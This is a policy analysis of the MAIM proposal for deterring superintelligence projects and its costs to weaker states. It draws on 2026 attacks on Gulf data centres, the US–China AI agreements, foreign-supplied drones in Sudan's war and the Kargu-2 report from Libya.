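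Mueller and Mazarr, two of the RAND critics, prefer to make attacks less rewarding. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to survive disruption. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. This approach is closer than Mutual Assured AI Malfunction to the Cold War idea of a second-strike capability.

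### What the authors say about other states

Hendrycks and his co-authors focus mainly on the powers that could build superintelligence or sabotage it, and mention other countries in passing. Hendrycks and Khoja mention the fears of allies, and worry that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals. The advice to keep data centres away from cities would protect local people in any country. Weaker states would also gain if MAIM stopped one power from dominating everyone else. The points below about data centres abroad, stray cyberattacks and chip shortages are inferences from the proposal, supported by events where possible.

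### Data centres in third countries

An attack on a data centre in the United States would be extremely risky for China. Delaney observes that China apparently has no way to strike the American mainland with long-range missiles that Washington would know were not nuclear. An American-owned data centre in a third country would probably be a safer target because it is not on American soil. In terms of the earlier worked example, the stake might be similar but the chance of escalation much lower.

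But the stake would be similar only if the site mattered to the project. Destroying servers in Abu Dhabi would not stop a training run in Texas. This protects most host countries now, but would protect them less if American companies moved more of their most advanced work abroad. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a data-centre complex that would use 5 gigawatts of power, more than two Hoover Dams produce. Officials said OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, planned to eventually use a fifth of it.

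The Iran war of 2026 has already shown that data centres in the Gulf are vulnerable. According to MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), Iran launched swarms of drones at American data centres the day after the United States and Israel began their strikes. Amazon confirmed in early March that Amazon Web Services sites in the UAE and Bahrain had suffered structural damage, power cuts and water damage from firefighting. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility.

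The damage has lasted. Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that Amazon admitted in September that it could not recover data stored only in one of its three UAE zones. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline, with damage in several zones. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach. MSN adds that OpenAI had not signed a lease for the new complex. Iran also claimed in July that its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain, but that claim rests on the Iranian military's own announcement (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026).

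The Revolutionary Guard said it had struck Amazon for supporting the American military, and gave no sign of trying to stop a superintelligence project, so these attacks were not an early case of MAIM. They also happened in a war, so they can't be a cost of stability. But they confirm part of the inference, since an enemy of the United States treated American data centres in smaller countries as targets, and local customers lost services and data. The advice to build in remote places would not help every host, because some are as small as Bahrain, which is about the size of New York City.

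Attacks on the chip supply chain could do far more harm, and much of that chain runs through Taiwan. If a rival tried to cripple an American project by cutting off its chips, Taiwan would suffer first. Deterrence might still leave Taiwan better off than an open race, which Rendall and colleagues think would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

### Cyberattacks that spread

Cyberattacks can hurt countries that have no data centre worth bombing. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes two malware outbreaks from 2017. The first, WannaCry, infected more than 200,000 computers worldwide and disrupted hospitals across England until a young researcher found a way to switch it off.

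The second, NotPetya, began in Ukraine on 27 June. Attackers hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, a program that many Ukrainian businesses used to file their taxes. NotPetya was designed to destroy data but disguised as ransomware, so paying the ransom was useless. It spread between computers without anyone's help, and multinational companies with offices in Ukraine soon found it on their networks elsewhere. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, and Russia denied responsibility.

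A White House estimate put the total damage at more than $10 billion. Some of the largest reported losses were:

| Company | Home country | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|
| Merck (medicines) | United States | $870 million |
| FedEx (deliveries) | United States | $400 million |
| Saint-Gobain (building materials) | France | $384 million |
| Maersk (shipping) | Denmark | Up to $300 million |
| Mondelez (food) | United States | $188 million |

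These five companies account for about $2.1 billion, or a fifth of the total, and all are from rich countries. Ukraine was the target, and one of its ministers estimated that the attack wiped a tenth of the country's computers. But the best-documented damage outside Ukraine did not fall mainly on weaker states. Dollar figures may understate those states' losses, because a hospital in a poor country has little revenue to lose but may still struggle to replace its computers.

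Sabotage of an AI project would not necessarily spread like this. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, reached roughly 100,000 computers but did almost no harm to most of them, because its designers made it act only on equipment like Iran's. Anyone trying to secretly ruin one training run would have good reason to be just as careful.

The bigger danger for bystanders comes from open attacks on power, cooling or cloud systems that an AI project shares with ordinary users. AI Frontiers quotes the proposal's aim of reducing the risk of "maiming datacenters that merely run consumer-facing AI services". But a clinic abroad that kept its records in the same building as an AI project could still lose them, much as some of Amazon's Gulf customers lost their data. If MAIM prevented wars but made such sabotage routine, it would be shifting real costs onto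 these bystanders.

### Chips and models

Nonproliferation could burden weaker states even if nobody attacked a data centre. *Superintelligence Strategy* aims it at terrorists, but a seller can't be sure where a chip will end up, so controls tend to cover whole countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that exempted 18 close allies and partners and capped exports of advanced chips to most other countries. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply, so there is no record of what the caps would have cost.

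Access to models has been unequal too. In spring 2026 the American company Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to 12 partners, mostly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could repair their own systems. The American government and Britain's AI Security Institute also had access, and the European Union had received an offer of access. Chatham House warned in June that most other governments had no access and could come to depend on American companies for their cyberdefence.

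Yet the restriction probably protected those governments too, because countries with weak defences would be easy victims if criminals got hold of such a model. Simply removing the controls could leave these countries worse off. They would benefit most if their own defenders got early access and the model was not released publicly.

Rivalry explains most of these controls better than stability does. Washington began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 to stay ahead. Rivalry also gives some weaker states a way to bargain. After years of lobbying, the UAE persuaded the Trump administration to give it the same access to chips as European countries. Other governments could offer energy or public data to whichever side helped them, although Chatham House cautions that this would not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis.

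Stability could take that bargaining power away. If the United States and China agreed to keep dangerous AI from everyone else, a government that one of them refused could no longer turn to the other. Chinese companies now publish many of their models for anyone to download, and a joint agreement might end that too.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a precedent. Washington and Moscow largely drafted it together as their relations improved. Most countries gave up the right to build nuclear weapons in return for a promise of help with peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment to pursue disarmament. An AI agreement without comparable promises would be a fairly clear case of great powers shifting the burden of their own stability onto other countries.

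### Rivalry below the threshold

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote little about how the rivals would compete when neither was close to superintelligence. They expected the competition to continue, and their advice on drones would leave the United States better armed for it. But they proposed no rules for supplying such weapons to other countries or using them there. Delaney comes closer to the subject in an endnote, which mentions sanctions, export controls and proxy wars as other ways for states to pressure a rival.

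This omission matters because, if the stability–instability paradox holds, MAIM could leave both governments freer to compete in other countries. They might just as well become more cautious, for fear that a local conflict would lead to sabotage at home. The proposal gives little basis for choosing between these predictions. Its red lines concern the development of superintelligence, so arming one side in a civil war would not cross them.

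## The US–China agreements on AI in 2026

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and discussed AI each time. They agreed to hold talks about its dangers and to set up a channel for emergencies. According to an American account, they also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. These steps might make a war between the two countries slightly less likely, but they put almost no limits on what either country may do to weaker states, sell to them or test on their territory.

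### Beijing: "constructive strategic stability"

Xi introduced the phrase "constructive strategic stability" on 14 May, during the first visit to China by an American president since 2017, and the Trump administration quickly adopted it. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the two presidents agreed to aim for "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", based on fairness and reciprocity.

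*Between Beijing and Washington, how long can ‘constructive strategic stability’ last?* (Yu, 2026), a policy paper for an EU-funded research project on China, notes that Washington and Beijing had not publicly shared a description of their relationship for years before this one, and that they still interpret it differently. Chinese analysts generally take stability to cover far more than nuclear weapons. To Vima (2026) reported that the White House presented the summit as a businesslike trade reset, while Beijing presented it as the start of a framework that would last for years.

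In May, neither government promised anything as specific as crisis stability or arms-race stability. Yu expects China to use the calmer period to become self-reliant in technology, which is a way to keep competing. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) likewise describes few major new deals and unchanged strategic competition.

The summit produced little on AI. On the flight out of China, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". Asked what kind, he answered, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi*, 2026). Observers had hoped for a signed text on AI, but The Next Web (2026) reported that none came. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by contrast, credits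 the summit with making the two countries' approach to AI more pragmatic.

### Washington: a channel for AI incidents

On the day of the September summit, Trump said AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China felt the same way (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)).

Late the next day the White House published a fact sheet that went a little further. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the main provisions. The two countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and planned to hold the next exchange by November. They also agreed to create "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence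 sound fake. In these documents the term therefore means AI in general, not only the superhuman systems that the MAIM proposal addresses.

Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". It was unclear, though, which incidents would be serious enough for it, or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The fact sheet does not define which incidents qualify.

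Washington and Moscow were more precise in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Each government could judge whether the other had kept its word. If an AI agent from a Chinese laboratory broke into an American power company, neither government could tell from the 2026 fact sheet whether Beijing had a duty to notify Washington. The channel also connects only the two governments, so a country whose hospitals the same agent had disabled would have to learn about it some other way.

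China's Foreign Ministry also announced that the two sides had agreed to sign a memorandum on strengthening crisis communication and preventing crises between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The ministry's one-page statement gave few details. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level and military contacts as an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two leaders.

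Such contacts have broken down before during crises, when they were most needed. China suspended several military dialogues in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary. The two governments agreed to restore high-level military contacts that November. A new memorandum could reduce the risk of misunderstanding only if both sides use it during disputes.

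The September statements included terms on third countries, but none on how the two powers should treat them. Both governments opposed an Iranian nuclear weapon and said that no country should charge tolls on international waterways, at a time when Iran was asserting control over the Strait of Hormuz. Free passage would benefit many weaker states that import oil. Still, Washington and Beijing could evidently write rules for a third country when their own interests were at stake, yet they wrote none about supplying weapons to one.

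### Shenzhen: guardrails and human involvement

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Afterwards Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails for AI, but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports the interview and adds that Trump rejected strong AI regulation the same day. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two presidents' approaches to governing AI.

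The more important understanding became public a day later, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He called the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip.

The Chinese government's published account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military AI or guardrails. It reports that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against the risks of AI and keep AI under human control, and that they agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship. The omission doesn't prove Bessent wrong, since governments often leave things out of such accounts. But an earlier, narrower promise is better documented.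 In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing.

More than a week after the Shenzhen meeting, neither side had explained how the wider understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

The competition also continued. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. The two powers may have gained a little crisis stability in 2026, but they were still in an arms race. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

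### What is binding and what is only reported

A fact sheet or official meeting summary records a political commitment, which a government can abandon without breaking international law. The planned military memorandum would be a signed document, but governments often choose a memorandum because it doesn't bind them as a treaty would. The two understandings about AI from Shenzhen have an even weaker basis, since both became known through television interviews with Americans.

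| Term | Summit | Basis | Limit on conduct in third states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive relationship of strategic stability | Beijing | Written statements by both governments | None |
| Dialogue on AI | Washington | Written statements by both governments | None |
| Channel for AI incidents | Washington | Written statements by both governments | None |
| Memorandum on military crises | Washington | Chinese statement that both sides agreed to sign it | None announced |
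| Minimum guardrails | Shenzhen | Trump's interview | Unknown, because the leaders did not define them |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Shenzhen | Bessent's interview | Perhaps, for large operations |
| Action plan for the relationship | Shenzhen | Xinhua's account | Unknown until the two sides write it |

The promise of human involvement is the only announced term that might restrain what either power does to a weaker state. None of the terms stops either power from selling drones, targeting software or surveillance systems to such states. The American chip rules of November do cover data centres in third countries where Chinese companies rent computing power. But their purpose is to keep chips from China, and the host countries could lose customers as a result.

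The agreements contain no rule on testing comparable to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which named the places where its members could not explode nuclear weapons. A similar rule for AI might forbid either power from testing autonomous weapons in someone else's war. Without one, a company from either country can test its weapons there if the local government agrees.

The agreements do not address these subjects, but the laws of war, UN arms embargoes and each country's own export laws still apply. The agreements give weaker states no new protection.

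### Would "major" cover a small strike or a proxy?

Bessent described the understanding both broadly and more narrowly in one interview. He said that people should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes. He also said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

Suppose a commander approves an operation in which 200 drones each choose their own target. The broad version would require a person to be involved in all 200 choices, while the version about launching would require only one decision, at the start. The launching version would also allow a single autonomous drone to attack a pickup truck in a desert, because that would not count as a major operation.

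Governments have reasons to read words like "major" narrowly. In 2011, about three months into the air war over Libya, the Obama administration told Congress that the US role, which included drone strikes, did not amount to "hostilities" under a law that limits how long a president can fight without approval. By that standard, a few strikes on a militia would hardly count as "major". Small strikes on people in weaker states are the kind most likely to fall outside the promise, while a battle between American and Chinese forces would almost certainly fall inside it.

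The word "involved" is just as flexible. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires that autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", which need not mean that a person approves each shot. At UN talks in 2022, China argued for banning only a narrow class of weapons that, among other things, act without any human control and cannot be stopped once started. Both governments could probably promise to keep people involved without changing any weapon they already plan to build.

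Even the broad version of the rule doesn't cover proxies. An official decides whether a great power sends drones to a government or a rebel group, so a human is already involved. The client, which made no promise in Shenzhen, then decides how to use them. To close this gap, Washington and Beijing would have to make their customers accept the same rule, for example by supplying targeting software only to buyers who agree that a person will approve each strike. The United States already attaches conditions to many arms sales and sends inspectors to check on the equipment, so the idea is practical, though enforcing it against a militia would be much harder.

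### Could the agreements shift costs?

The agreements are too recent to have caused the conflicts and sales that critics usually cite. Sudan's war, for instance, began in 2023. But the agreements could affect what the two powers do next.

Like any hotline, the incident channel could lower the risk of escalation without lowering the stakes. In the earlier worked example, the power did not intervene when the chance of escalation was 2% and would do so only if it fell below 0.7%, so a fall to 1.5% would not change its decision. An undefined incident channel and an unsigned memorandum seem unlikely to achieve the required cut of about two-thirds. A detailed agreement that both militaries practised using might come closer, so better crisis management could increase the risk to weaker states.

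Taiwan could bear a cost more directly. Yu finds that the May summit left the legal basis of American policy towards Taiwan unchanged, but that Trump's rhetoric and priorities elsewhere may have led Chinese strategists to doubt that the United States would accept the consequences of intervening. In Shenzhen, Xi asked the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and by Xinhua's account Trump replied that it "does not support" independence. American officials have used those words for decades, so they do not by themselves show a concession. But if Washington did weaken its support for Taiwan to keep relations calm, Taiwan would bear the cost of a stability it had no part in negotiating.

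The arrangement may also be short-lived. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump told Xi the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029. Yu thinks domestic priorities will decide how long the calm lasts, especially the cost of living and Middle Eastern wars for the US and technological self-reliance for China.

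### How other countries see it

More than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states called in February 2023 for a treaty on autonomous weapons, and West African governments made a similar appeal in April 2024. They wanted a binding text, open to all countries, that would protect people everywhere and apply to small strikes as well as large ones. The Shenzhen understanding, by contrast, is a private promise between two of the countries most likely to build such weapons.

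In the TIME essay *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Vashistha (2026) objects that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. Vashistha, who leads a programme on global AI at Cornell University in the United States, connects this to the growing competition between Washington and Beijing. Because this complaint is about rivalry, it only partly supports the claim about stability. Other countries could be just as powerless if the competition eased and the two powers began to set rules together.

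Yu expects both the US–China relationship and a possible change in the transatlantic alliance to have lasting effects on the European Union and Britain. European governments also had no seat at the three meetings and depend on the United States for much of their defence, though Europe is not weak in the way Sudan is.

In Southeast Asia, the more common fear has been rivalry itself. Lee Hsien Loong, then Singapore's prime minister, wrote in 2020 that countries in the region did not want to have to choose between the United States and China.

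### The case for calmer relations

Lee's point suggests how smaller states could gain from the thaw. When two powers are hostile, each tends to punish countries for dealing with the other. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. If Washington worried less about China, a country in the UAE's position might be able to buy American chips and keep its Chinese suppliers. It could then compare prices, and it would have less to fear if either seller threatened to cut it off.

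Friendlier diplomacy between the United States and China had not yet given third countries more freedom. In November, Washington tightened its chip rules for data centres in those countries in the same week that Trump and Xi embraced in Shenzhen. Bessent said the United States wanted to "de-risk" its relationship with China without cutting economic ties. To a country that hosts such a data centre, de-risking and cutting ties could look much the same.

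A thaw could also weaken the bargaining power that smaller states get from rivalry. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. Chinese commentators claimed that this made Washington afraid of losing the AI race. Smaller states would probably do best if US–China relations were calm enough for them to deal with both powers, but both still competed for their business. Relations in late 2026 were close to this, since the two powers had a truce but no settlement.

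New international bodies might give these countries more influence too. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, which it has promoted as a way to share the benefits of AI with developing countries. Members could get training and technical help, and would have a place to complain about larger states' conduct. A country that can't build advanced AI might value that more than another US–China promise to hold talks.

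The American government opposes this kind of institution. After the September summit Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected what he called "a globalist scheme of control". Stan adds that Washington had also asked the G20, whose members include India, Brazil and South Africa, not to govern AI. Better relations with Beijing have therefore not made the United States more willing to give other countries a say.

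A Chinese-led organisation could still be useful without the United States, but it could not restrain American companies or the American military. Its members would also depend on China for much of the technology and training. They would gain most if the organisation set conditions on the surveillance systems and military software that China exports, but China has little reason to propose that.

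## Sudan's war since 2023: foreign backers and imported drones

The US–China agreements of 2026 do not limit the supply of weapons to civil wars. Outside powers have supplied weapons for Sudan's war since it began in April 2023, when the regular army started fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that had been its partner in government. Both sides now use imported drones to bomb towns far behind the front. Foreign weapons have killed many Sudanese civilians. But the war had domestic causes and most of the suppliers are regional powers, so the link between these deaths and stability between Washington and Beijing is doubtful.

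### How the war began

The RSF grew out of the Janjaweed, militias that the Sudanese government used against rebels in the western region of Darfur from 2003. Its commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, and the army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seized power in a coup in October 2021. The Jerusalem Post (2026) traces the war to a power struggle between their forces before a planned transition to civilian rule. The plan would have merged the RSF into the army, but the two men could not agree on how quickly or under whose command.

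By April 2026 the war had killed at least 59,000 people, according to Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), an independent monitoring group cited in The Independent's *Officials warn Sudan conflict has been 'abandoned' as war enters fourth year* (2026). Aid groups think the true toll could be much higher, because they can't reach many combat areas.

### Who arms the RSF

The best-documented foreign supply line runs from the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Amnesty International's *Advanced Chinese Weaponry Provided by UAE Identified in Breach of Arms Embargo* (2025) traced two Chinese weapons to the UAE. One was an AH-4 howitzer, which only the UAE is known to have imported from China. The army captured it when the RSF fled Khartoum, the capital, in March 2025. The other was a GB50A guided bomb used in an RSF drone strike in North Darfur that reportedly killed 13 people. Markings on its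 fragments showed it was made in 2024.

The howitzer is better evidence than the bomb because it has only one known buyer. The case about the bomb depends on Amnesty's inference that the Chinese drones able to drop it, the Wing Loong II and the FeiHong-95, reached the RSF from the UAE. Norinco, the Chinese state-owned company that makes both weapons, had not answered Amnesty's letters by publication. Salem Aljaberi, a UAE official, called the claims "baseless" and denied that his country was arming anyone in the war (China-Global South Project's *UAE Denies Supplying Chinese Weapons to Sudan Paramilitaries* (2025)).

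In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that a network of people and organisations in the UAE, Chad, southeastern Libya and Somalia's self-governing Puntland region had supplied the RSF with weapons, drones and personnel. According to Sudan Tribune's *Foreign support, deadly drone strikes in Sudan war* (2026), cargo planes used hubs in Puntland and Libya, and the supplies then entered Sudan through Chad or the airport at Nyala, the RSF's base in Darfur. A separate UN panel found that a Libyan battalion under General Khalifa Haftar gave the RSF a rear base near the town of Kufra, MyJoyOnline reports.

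The UAE told the mission that it gave the RSF no military, logistical, financial or political support. Chad denied that anyone had used its facilities for military supplies, and the mission concluded that private networks had used remote parts of the Chadian border. The mission accused people and organisations in the UAE rather than the Emirati government. Its standard of proof, "reasonable grounds", is lower than a criminal court's.

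Human Rights Watch's *Sudan* blames the UAE itself. It found that an Abu Dhabi security company had hired hundreds of Colombian military contractors since 2024 to fight alongside the RSF, and that they trained at bases in the UAE. The UN mission puts the number of Colombians at up to 2,000. Colombia's government says it opposes mercenary work and is trying to stop it.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a draft UN report found that three Boeing 727s linked to a private American military contractor's business network had carried mercenaries, weapons and drones for the RSF. The contractor's business partner denies any connection to the group.

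### Who arms the army

ACLED traces the army's drone technology to Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt, according to The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026). There is less public evidence about the army's foreign support, partly because investigators have studied it less. The UN mission's chairman, Mohamed Chande Othman, told the Human Rights Council in September that the inquiry into that support was still in its initial phase (UN Geneva, *HRC63*, 2026).

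The mission has matched wreckage from army strikes in Darfur and Kordofan, the region to its east, to the Turkish Bayraktar Akinci drone. It also identified the Yiha III, a loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area, then dives into its target and explodes). Sudan Tribune calls the Yiha III Chinese, but other accounts describe a joint Turkish and Pakistani design, so its origin is uncertain.

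Russia has helped both sides. The US government accused Russia's Wagner Group of giving the RSF anti-aircraft missiles in 2023. Wagner denied this. Russia later moved closer to the army while seeking a naval base on the Red Sea. Egypt has long supported the army politically, but in 2024 it denied an RSF accusation that Egyptian aircraft had bombed RSF troops. The National (2026) reports that the Century Foundation, an American think tank, found that ties between the army and Yemen's Houthi rebels have expanded arms smuggling in the region. The National is an Abu Dhabi newspaper, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the army's suppliers.

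Sudan's government objects to investigators treating it as the RSF's equal, and says foreign support for the RSF is prolonging the war (Dabanga's *UN Human Rights Council urged to widen Sudan arms embargo*). The government has a legal point, since states may normally buy weapons abroad and the UN arms embargo covers only Darfur. But the embargo forbids the government to move weapons into Darfur without UN approval, and some of the Akinci wreckage was found there.

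### What the drones do

| Drone | Maker | Used by | How it attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing Loong II | Chengdu Aircraft, China | RSF | Drops bombs or fires missiles, then returns |
| FeiHong-95 | Aerospace Times Feihong, China | RSF | Drops bombs or fires missiles, then returns |
| Bayraktar Akinci | Baykar, Turkey | Army | Drops bombs or fires missiles, then returns |
| Yiha III | Disputed | Army | Dives into its target and explodes |

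Imported drones changed the balance of air power. The army previously dominated the air with drones and crewed aircraft, according to ACLED, but in 2025 the RSF obtained more FeiHong-95s and began to threaten Khartoum and Port Sudan, which are roughly 900 and 1,500 kilometres from Nyala. The army moved some aircraft to neighbouring Eritrea.

Both sides have hit places full of civilians. On 4 December 2025, RSF drones struck a kindergarten in Kalogi, South Kordofan, and then the rescuers and a hospital. The strikes killed 114 people, about 60 of them children. On 20 March 2026, the first day of the Eid holiday, the army struck a teaching hospital in Ed Daein, East Darfur, killing 70 people. The attack left more than two million people without access to critical health services.

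Drone strikes on infrastructure can also harm people who are not hit. In just over two weeks from 20 October 2026, the RSF carried out 29 drone strikes on electricity and fuel sites in 11 states, according to a UN press release carried by allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). The resulting blackouts interrupted dialysis, surgery and water supplies. After an earlier attack on the power supply in the city of Kosti, water treatment failed and cholera spread.

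### Strikes and deaths

| Period | Counted by | Drone strikes | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ACLED | About 285 | Nearly 400 fighters and civilians |
| 2025 | ACLED | 515 | At least 2,670 fighters and civilians |
| January–February 2026 | ACLED | At least 198 | 478 people, in the 52 strikes with civilian casualties |
| January–June 2026 | UN human rights office | No total | More than 1,110 civilians |
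| July–October 2026 | UN human rights office | No total | Nearly 520 civilians |

The 2024 figures are calculated from the increases ACLED reports for 2025, which were 81% for strikes and nearly 600% for deaths. The average strike therefore killed roughly four times as many people in 2025 as in 2024. Strikes more than doubled in early 2026, from 43 a month to 99. ACLED revises its counts, and Sudan Tribune cites an earlier total of 472 strikes for 2025.

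The two organisations' death tolls are not comparable because the UN office counts only civilians whose deaths it can confirm. By its count, the war killed more than 2,230 civilians in the first ten months of 2026, and drones killed more than 1,630 (73%) of them.

In 2025, though, fighters on the ground killed far more people than drones did. The RSF captured El Fasher, the army's last stronghold in Darfur, that October and massacred civilians there. *UCDP* (2026), an annual report from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, names this massacre as the main reason deaths from deliberate attacks on civilians worldwide reached about 76,500 that year, the highest figure since 1994. Drones still contributed, because Colombian contractors operated them for the RSF before and during the city's capture.

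### People still choose the targets

Most of the drones investigators have documented in Sudan are remotely piloted, not AI-enabled. A crew on the ground watches the video from a Wing Loong II or a FeiHong-95, picks a target and releases the weapon. A guided bomb such as the GB50A then steers itself towards the target the crew selected.

Baykar advertises AI in the Akinci's electronics, and software on drones of this class can keep a camera on a target that the operator has marked. Such tracking would make the Akinci AI-enabled, but the crew still decides whether to attack. Less is known about the loitering munitions. Some models fly to coordinates that a person enters before launch, which needs no AI, while others can recognise targets. There is no good public evidence that any drone in Sudan has selected a target by itself.

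The Colombian contractors are evidence that humans controlled the RSF's drones. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that they directly operated combat drones, and the RSF would hardly have brought in people from another continent if software could do their job. Sudan therefore gives little support to the idea that AI has made foreign intervention cheaper, since affordable aircraft and hired crews were enough. But the RSF's need for these crews suggests that AI could matter later, because a force that no longer had to find and train operators could fly many more drones.

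### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known report of an autonomous attack comes from Libya, where the government in Tripoli, with Turkish support, drove back Haftar's forces in 2020. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that explodes on or near its target. The panel wrote that the autonomous systems had been programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

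The panel found that Turkey had sent Kargu-2s to Libya in breach of a UN embargo, and it described what the weapon could do without a data link. It did not identify an attack in which a Kargu-2 operated that way, or anyone killed by one. Because the panel wrote "or", it is also unclear which weapons hit the retreating troops. Newspapers around the world took the panel's account to mean that a robot had killed people on its own for the first time, which was more than the panel had established.

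Some accounts added that Haftar's troops "suffered significant casualties" from these weapons, but the panel's report uses that phrase for his Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems. The mistake appears in an article from The Verge, which Rešlová reprints as teaching material in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The article is otherwise cautious and quotes two researchers who interpreted the panel's report differently. Zachary Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" that the Kargu-2 had used machine learning to attack, while Jack McDonald of King's College London said nobody could be sure.

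STM, which makes the Kargu-2, denied this. Its chief executive said an operator has to press a button and can cancel the attack, according to EurAsian Times. Ismail Demir, a senior Turkish defence official, said Turkish forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order (TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*). Both men had a product or a policy to defend, and STM had itself advertised the drone as using machine learning against vehicles and people. But the Kargu-2 can also be flown manually, so the advertising doesn't show how anyone used it in Libya.

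Wreckage wouldn't show whether a Kargu-2 had attacked autonomously either. As Kallenborn pointed out, the drone looks the same in both modes because the difference is in the software. Proof would require something like the drone's logs, its settings before launch or testimony from the crew. Investigators in Sudan face the same problem, since they can learn from fragments who made a drone but seldom who or what chose its target.

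The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) argues that the debate about a first robot killing missed the more important issue of whether the weapon could comply with the laws of war. Software that recognises a soldier may not recognise that the soldier is wounded or trying to surrender, and the troops in Libya were retreating.

### Did great-power stability play a part?

Washington and Beijing did not have a stable relationship when Sudan's war began, two months after their dispute over the Chinese balloon. Nuclear deterrence gave them some crisis stability, but they were already racing in AI. Their thaw came only in May 2026, three years into the war and after the surge in drone strikes, so it can't have caused the war or the surge.

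The UN figures show no sign that the thaw has made the war worse since then. Drones killed about 185 civilians a month in the first half of 2026 and about 130 a month from July to October. This is weak evidence, because the rainy season usually slows ground fighting and drone strikes surged again in October. allAfrica reports at least 306 deaths from drone strikes in the first three weeks of that month.

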